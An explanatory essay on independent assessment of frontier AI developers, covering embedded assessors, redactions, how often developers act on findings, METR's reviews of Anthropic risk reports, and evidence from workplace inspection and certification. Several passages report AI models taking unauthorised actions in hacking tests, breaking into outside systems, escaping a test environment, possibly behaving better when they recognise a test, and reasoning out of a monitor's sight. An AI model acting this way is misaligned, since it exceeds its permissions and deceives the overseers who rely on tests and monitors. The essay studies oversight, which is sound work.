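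Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, has commercial ties to OpenAI that are harder to ignore. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is weak evidence for anyone who wants an independent opinion.

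### How the terms changed

METR's early reviews of Anthropic relied on documents and interviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and samples of test data, and key employees answered questions. Anthropic also completed a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument, but METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's redactions, and METR said they were reasonable. For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

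An earlier version of the 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which is one purpose of a review. Outsiders can't tell from the counts alone whether METR had also become more lenient. When Anthropic planned changes to another report in 2026, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews and explained the differences, so readers could judge for themselves.

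Anthropic kept considerable control over METR's text for most of this period. It could edit METR's September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), although METR approved the final wording. It could also veto or redact Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August risk report. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But both companies privately sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work.

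Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

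The table compares the main arrangements for which the terms are public.

| Assessment | What the assessors can see | Time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, staff interviews | Several rounds of drafts, ending in October 2025 | METR may comment on Anthropic's redactions; checklist answers stay private |
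| METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, the model itself | 10 working days with the model | Anthropic may edit; METR approves the final text |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; private information on monitoring | A one-month window, February to March 2026 | No company approves the report; each may redact its own information or leave silently |
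| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026; about 2.5 full-time staff | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose this |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, six staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
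| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with raw reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

### What readers can check after redaction

METR published the study of research speed in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

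METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also published benchmark results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative ways of analysing these results give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the method. But they can't check how METR weighed the evidence that Anthropic removed. This is a serious limitation because METR explains that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert could have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

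Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing from it. It removed far more from a study by embedded assessors, to whom it had given much better access. The difference probably has more to do with what the assessors saw than with how open the company was, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single report, while the embedded assessors saw a great deal that a rival would want to know.

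Private access can still correct a misleading impression. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but only someone with the private version could see how close to two the estimate was.

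Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, if it has access to them. If it doesn't, and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

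Employees may also hesitate to speak up. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". One such blind spot was the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run, which a casual conversation might have revealed sooner than a review of Anthropic's policies. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

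Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it would have to leave that out of its public report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of its foundation's board. The committee could press for a fix, but customers, insurers and other developers would be unable to respond.

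### The dispute over embedded assessors

Some critics think that working inside a company will make assessors too sympathetic to it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor at Newcastle University who specialises in law and technology, calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, imagines auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. He also objects to companies reserving any right to redact.

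Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as no documents at all. It is difficult to give assessors that access without also giving them the chance to become friends with the people whose work they are assessing.

Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks can be examined properly only from inside the company. An assessor may need to know whether the company's monitors cover the AI agents that matter, whether staff follow up alerts, and whether an agent can get around its permissions. The answers depend on live systems and daily practice, which a company can't easily package and send to an outsider. On-site inspection is common in other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production. Apollo Research agrees that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself.

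Both sides may be right, because limited access reduces what assessors find and capture by the company reduces what they report. Suppose an outsider finds 20% of the flaws in a company's internal practices and reports 95% of those, while an embedded assessor finds 60% but reports only half of them because it has become too friendly with the staff.

outside assessor: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19

embedded assessor: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

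The embedded assessor still reports more flaws than the outsider. It would report fewer only if it disclosed less than about 32% of what it found, which is slightly below the rate for Gujarat's auditors on the usual terms. A friendly assessor might also tell the developer about flaws it leaves out of the public report, so the developer could still fix them. But a clean report from an embedded assessor is likely to reassure people more than one from an outsider, so it does more damage if it is wrong.

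The Gujarat experiment offers some evidence on capture. Its auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory and faced a three-year limit on auditing the same one, yet many of their reports were false. When the terms changed, the same audit firms reported more honestly. Duflo and colleagues discuss earlier psychological work suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests, and their results count against the strongest version of that claim. But none of the auditors worked alongside factory staff for months, so the experiment doesn't settle Chiodo's concern about friendship.

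### Would the proposed minimum conditions help?

More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded assessment in September 2026. The letter calls for independence from frontier companies, several assessors with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees.

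The last condition gives Charnock and colleagues most of the access they want. OpenAI's terms fall well short of it. The letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, which are hard to have if evaluators may speak only to employees on an approved list. Company observers in the room would also make candor harder, although Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators as one way to protect trade secrets.

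The conditions are less effective against capture. They rule out payment that depends on the findings and call for funding that would survive an unflattering report. But they leave the choice of assessor with the company, whereas the experiment in Gujarat took that choice away. A company can punish an assessor by not inviting it back. Protection from lawsuits would not prevent that, and an assessor with secure funding could still lose the access it needs. Compulsory audits would not necessarily change this. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to retain a third party for a yearly audit. Under that wording, the developer hires the auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did.

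Several assessors working at the same company would provide some protection, because one could contradict another that had become too lenient. The letter asks companies to let assessors share their disagreements, but it does not address how long an assessor may stay, so friendships could still develop over several years.

The letter also allows redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report in November may well have met that standard. Stricter wording might not help much, because the same information can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to risk. For example, anyone judging how quickly AI is speeding up research at Anthropic needs to know which methods are working, and a competitor would most like to know the same thing.

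A back-check could reduce this problem without making the secrets public. A second organisation, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could repeat a random fifth of the first assessor's private analyses and publish only whether it agreed. Readers would then have more reason to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't see. OpenAI's programme will provide a little of this checking, since Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour during training. But they are investigating different questions, and OpenAI chose them both.

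## What changes once the assessors have reported?

After an assessor reports, the developer usually decides what happens next. In the bank example, the developer acted on half of the findings, but that figure was a guess. A study from November 2026 gives a first idea of the real figure.

### 179 serious findings, 25 public responses

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, traces what companies and governments did after outsiders reported a problem with a frontier model. The researchers started with 449 published reports and narrowed them down in stages.

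| Stage | Number | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | Reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, March 2023 to August 2026 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | Separate findings about frontier models in those reports |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
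| Significant findings | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the researchers had set in advance |
| Adequate public response | 25 | The company documented a specific and proportionate mitigation and credited it explicitly |
| No adequate public response | 154 | Everything else |

86.0% of the significant findings had no adequate public response. A mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

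Suppose an assessor reports that the bank's assistant accepts forged confirmations. The developer's release notes would count only if they named a specific change and mentioned the assessor's report. A promise of "better protection against fraud" would not be specific enough. A note that the assistant now ignores pasted confirmations would be, and if it also mentioned the report, it would count whether or not anyone had checked that the change worked.

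The study uses the developers' own frameworks to decide what is hazardous, so it is hard for a company to dismiss the findings as trivial. For the same reason, the study probably leaves out many ordinary harms, such as the bank's mistaken payments, which those frameworks were not written to cover. Deciding what is "proportionate" requires judgement, and Casper has a view on it, having signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September.

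The 86% doesn't show that companies ignored 154 serious findings. A developer may repair a flaw quietly to avoid telling attackers which trick worked. It may have found the flaw itself and see no reason to credit anyone else, which might be what happened at Anthropic with the early version of Claude Opus 4. A new model may lack the flaw, and nobody writes that up. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

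Some of the smoothest repairs may not appear in the study. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample contract terms that keep an assessor's work on unreleased models confidential unless OpenAI approves its publication. If an assessor finds a flaw before release and OpenAI fixes it, the researchers may never have a public report to count.

Any estimate of the share of findings developers act on therefore depends on how often they announce their repairs and give credit for them. The table's figure of 25 responses out of 179 comes from the Belfer study, and the announcement rates are illustrative.

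| Share of repairs that developers announce and credit | Implied share of findings acted on | What the assessment saves the bank (dollars a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 21,000 |
| Half | 28% | 42,000 |
| A quarter | 56% | 84,000 |
| One in seven | 98% | 148,000 |

The assumed 50% is still possible only if developers leave nearly three quarters of their repairs undisclosed. That share seems high to me for companies that like to advertise their safety work, though nobody outside them can rule it out.

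The table also gives equal weight to all 179 findings, so it doesn't show whether the 25 with a public response were the most serious or just the easiest to fix.

Governments could act where companies don't, but they rarely do. The Belfer researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Repairs that companies have described

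In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of repairs they had made after working with the American and British government institutes. OpenAI, for example, blocked CAISI's hijacking attack within one business day. The British institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over a longer period, so it could retest them as they changed. Anthropic wrote that the institutes' testers had got past its filters by disguising harmful requests, and that one such attack led it to restructure its safeguards rather than only block that trick. Restructuring takes longer but is more likely to stop new disguises too.

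Outside assessment sometimes changes a test rather than the product. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology or hacking. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on the method and results, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response. It then published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI's 2025 post on external testing describes no other specific change. The revised procedure would not count as a mitigation under the Belfer rules, although a better test could well change a decision about release.

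AISI's hacking tests of July 2026 led to a much fuller exchange. AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of the 79 runs by the other six models. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment work on 31 August. Its full reply came on 23 October, 80 days after AISI published the findings, when it released *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report.

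It is still unclear whether anyone has fixed the behaviour. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised that they were being tested. If the models had recognised the test, the flaw may still be there, and a retest of the same kind would not reveal it.

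The right repair also depends on the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. If a network setting caused the break-ins, an engineer can correct it quickly. But if the model is reckless, the same thing can happen wherever it has real access, and the developer has to change how it trains the model.

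By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as its own operational security. Its own staff had already described the same biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its models, but the problem had persisted.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling material for METR when they found the transcripts their first search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in. A count of assessors' findings would not include this break-in, but Anthropic might not have found it without the coming review.

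### One company's risk in five reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about catastrophic risk five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with the company's conclusion every time, for reasons that had little to do with the strength of the company's safeguards.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | What METR's verdict drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees, with reservations about two of three main arguments | Limited abilities and experience with earlier models |
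| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 | Agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak | Partly, weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agrees, but finds the evidence in the report inadequate | Later evidence that the model could not do it |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment in the July models | Agrees, but doubts that the methods would detect a higher risk | Mainly limited abilities |
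| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research by the July models | Agrees, but thinks the models may have crossed an early warning threshold | Extensive private data, much of it redacted |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) made the first of these claims. Its three main arguments were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first argument and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It thought the model could in theory make harmful choices by a kind of instinct, without writing down reasoning that a monitor could read. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

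METR asked Anthropic to track incidents, run more tests and filter its training data. It also wanted the report to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion. None of the problems METR listed was severe enough to overturn that conclusion.

METR's main worry in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was that evaluation awareness might have made the results of Anthropic's misalignment tests on Opus 4.6 too favourable. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that conceals a model's aims.

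METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it is available only after release, so it can't inform the decision to release a model. It also covers only the incidents that people notice, and the fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for seven months. That break-in happened during a test, so it reveals little about ordinary use, and it might not have changed METR's view of catastrophic risk. But a record without known incidents is weaker evidence if a real incident can stay hidden that long.

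In May METR reviewed a different risk, that AI could take over research and speed it up too much for people to keep control. Anthropic's case relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small number of responses, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes these problems as significant. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But its own tests of the model, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research, persuaded METR that the risk was very low.

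METR asked for a larger and better survey, and for other indicators that would give earlier warning. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself. By November this was the central question in METR's review, and METR wanted Anthropic to describe the speed-up as roughly twofold.

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to low in August, it thought that the evidence could still support very low. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted "low" in October, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. (The rating for automated research seems to have risen too. ai.rud.is describes it as staying at low, but METR's May review records the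 February claim as very low.)

Anthropic responded to METR mostly by correcting and revising its reports. A better-argued report reduces risk only if it leads someone to decide differently about a model, and in all five reviews METR endorsed the conclusion Anthropic had already reached.

### When limited ability is no longer a reason

A model that cannot carry out an attack won't carry one out, whatever its aims, so limited ability is a good reason to think the risk is low. It is also a reason that expires. For misaligned behaviour, the risk has roughly three parts:

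risk of catastrophe = chance that the model tries × chance that it is able to × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

Suppose the chances are 5%, 1% and 40% (illustrative figures).

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0002

The risk is 1 in 5,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 100. To bring the risk back to 1 in 5,000 without better training, the safeguards would have to fail only 0.8% of the time instead of 40%.

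An assessor would need to run about 375 independent attacks without the safeguards failing once to show that they are that good. Running that many is manageable, but it is hard to make the attacks as clever as those of a model more capable than any the assessor has tested.

Anthropic's argument has already changed. In 2025 its first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes. In its August 2026 report, the first claim is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which could be true even of a model that works well for many hours. For the worst case, in which a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows it, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". One limitation it lists is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. By its own account, then, the company could not yet rely on safeguards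 alone.

This makes METR's earlier requests more urgent than the verdicts suggest. Evaluation awareness and concealed reasoning mattered less while models could do little harm. Once models are capable of more, these two problems will determine whether anyone should trust the training and the monitors. Research on them is slow. Seven months after METR asked for deeper study of evaluation awareness, Anthropic and AISI still could not agree whether it explained the better behaviour of newer models. A verdict of "low" would be more useful if the assessor listed the abilities that would invalidate it, so that the developer would have to make a new case before deploying a model that has them.

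### From a finding to a repair

The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal arrangements for response, repair, verification and follow-up. The conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would help assessors find and publish problems, but none of them requires a company to act on the findings. A finding is much more likely to lead to a repair if somebody is responsible for it, there is a deadline, the developer replies publicly and an assessor tests the result.

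The bank's forged confirmations could easily go unaddressed. The developer can train the assistant to ignore them, or the bank can add a second check, but each may expect the other to act. A similar misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left test environments connected to the internet. The owner also needs the authority to stop an activity. OpenAI saw its models escaping from a test environment in May and let the evaluation run. If the owner does nothing, the assessor needs to reach someone more senior. The letter does help here, because it asks companies to let evaluators communicate with company boards promptly and without filtering.

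In the first version of the bank example, the forged confirmations cost 150,000 dollars a year. A repair within a day would limit further losses to about 400 dollars, while one that took three months would allow 37,500. One deadline can't suit every flaw, because an engineer can patch software overnight but retraining a reckless model may take months. Very tight deadlines would also encourage hasty patches. The developer could meet a short deadline with a temporary measure, such as a cap on payments, and a longer one with the permanent repair.

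Developers should be able to reject a finding in their public reply, since assessors raise false alarms, but they should have to give reasons, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. They can leave out the details of an attack until the repair is in place. Replies would also settle much of the uncertainty in the Belfer figures by showing which of the 154 findings led to unannounced repairs and which led to nothing. Customers could then see which developers had acted on the findings.

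A retest can easily overstate how well a repair works. If the developer has trained the assistant to refuse the exact message that the assessor reported, resending that message will make the repair seem perfect, even though a forgery with different wording might still work 60% of the time. The assessor should therefore hold back some variations and use them only after the repair. If evaluation awareness is a concern, the retest also has to look different from the original test.

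OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce end after a few weeks or months, so if a flaw takes longer than that to fix, OpenAI will have to invite an assessor back to check the fix.

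## How much have inspection and certification reduced harm in other industries?

The Belfer researchers counted companies' responses to assessments, which does not show whether the assessments reduced harm. Nobody has measured that for AI yet. People who design AI oversight often borrow from older industries, but usually only to decide how to structure it. Stein and colleagues, for example, compared nine American auditing regimes without measuring how well any of them worked. A few studies in other industries have counted injuries, deaths or dishonest websites.

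Some of these studies are about government inspectors and others are about private certifiers, and results for one are weak evidence about the other. Government inspectors can usually fine a company and order it to correct a hazard. A company chooses and pays its private certifier, whose main sanction is to withhold a certificate.

### Government inspections of dangerous workplaces

The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint. A dangerous workplace may still have more injuries than its neighbours after an inspection that made it safer. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably improve whether or not an inspector comes.

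Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator inspected some firms in dangerous industries at random, so their safety records did not affect which ones it picked. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not picked. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, after conversion from what is evidently a logarithmic scale. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and their sales did not detectably change, although the data are consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

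Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs employers keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them. A useful inspection can therefore make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, regulators fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. Levine also testified that the improvement in safety lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

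Levine likened the study to a clinical trial, but a Department of Labor review rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers knew which firms the regulator had randomly selected for inspection but not the full list it had selected them from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors could also skip a selected firm, and some of the skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, so the effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than readers might expect from a study described as randomized.

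The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes with two to four times the average injury rate. Workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) in the year of the lottery and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the reduction among those inspected was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, calls it highly suggestive.

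That 4% is probably too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the other workplaces within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied the same programme over the five years after each inspection and estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, which works out to between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury avoided, not counting what employers paid for repairs.

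Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

None of these figures includes the effect of the threat of inspection. If every employer in an industry takes more care because an inspector might come, injuries also fall in the comparison group, and the study underestimates how much inspection reduces injuries.

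### Private certificates for workplaces and hospitals

OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing health and safety at work, is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 of the schemes that researchers have studied. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures rather than results, and private firms issued the certificates. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from some of the largest certifiers with American injury data for 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After matching similar workplaces and comparing how they changed over time, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%.

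This is about twice the effect of a government inspection, but the evidence is weaker because the certificates were not assigned at random. A company that decides to take safety seriously may apply for a certificate and hire a better safety manager in the same year, and the measured effect of the certificate would then include the effect of the manager.

Members of a safety scheme can appear to improve over time even if the scheme has no effect. Levine illustrates this with a federal scheme that recognises employers for good safety records. If 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the scheme's methods and the methods are useless, some firms will still have fewer injuries than average two years later by luck. Only those firms may join, so the members will appear to have gone from average to good. This error is less likely with OHSAS 18001, because firms did not need a low injury rate to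 qualify.

There are more studies of hospital accreditation, and their results are less encouraging. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, an American hospital must either pass a review by a state agency or pay a private accreditor, usually The Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed, using 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery.

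| Outcome within 30 days | Privately accredited | State-reviewed | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 lower (0.1 to 0.8 lower) |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | None (0.3 lower to 0.3 higher) |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 lower (0.4 to 1.3 lower) |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 higher (1.2 lower to 1.6 higher) |

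Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is a little too strong. Because they were testing four outcomes, they set a demanding threshold for statistical significance, and the difference in deaths among medical patients missed it. If that difference is real, it amounts to four fewer deaths per thousand patients at accredited hospitals. But accreditation may not be the cause. About 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and most were rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for this, but they expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation, since hospitals with more money are more likely to seek it.

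Every hospital in the study had some outside reviewer, so the results can show only whether private accreditors do better than government ones, not how accreditation compares with no oversight. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, suggests that the two kinds of review may have become more alike.

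Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argues that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. Of 170 published analyses that Pellegrini cites, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four went against it. A tally like this gives a small study of paperwork the same weight as a large study of deaths. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five reported none. Some of the 15 compared hospitals by how well they complied with accreditation standards, but a well-run hospital would probably do better at both compliance and medicine. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* tracked hospitals over time alongside a comparison group. It reports no significant improvement and a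 possible rise in deaths, with no clear explanation for the rise.

Accreditors' visits seem to change how staff behave while the accreditors are there. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (PSNet, 2018) describes a study by Barnett, Olenski and Jena of 1,984 hospitals around the time of unannounced Joint Commission surveys. Patients admitted during a survey were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the weeks before or after, probably because staff were more vigilant. Safety inspections may have had a longer-lasting effect because a guard on a machine stays in place after the inspector leaves.

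### When the less trustworthy want the seal

TRUSTe, a private organisation, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined about half a million popular websites to check whether those with the seal were more trustworthy. The safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

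Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which dishonest sites apply for certification more eagerly than honest ones. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it. A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses has more to gain, and if the certifier relies mostly on what applicants say about themselves, the fee is the only real obstacle.

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The share of TRUSTe's members that failed the tests also seems to have grown, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, assuming sites did not change their behaviour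 over the years.

BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to rule out luck. But BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only a few hundred certificates and eventually stopped accepting new applicants. A certifier that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

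TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed, that every certified site had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe was also certifying privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor was testing for other things, such as junk mail and spyware. This is a fair defence of TRUSTe's checks, but visitors probably took the seal as a broader promise. Even if TRUSTe improved every site it certified, those sites could still be worse than average because they started out worse. Edelman's comparison measures how well the seal predicts whether a site is trustworthy, rather than how certification changes the site.

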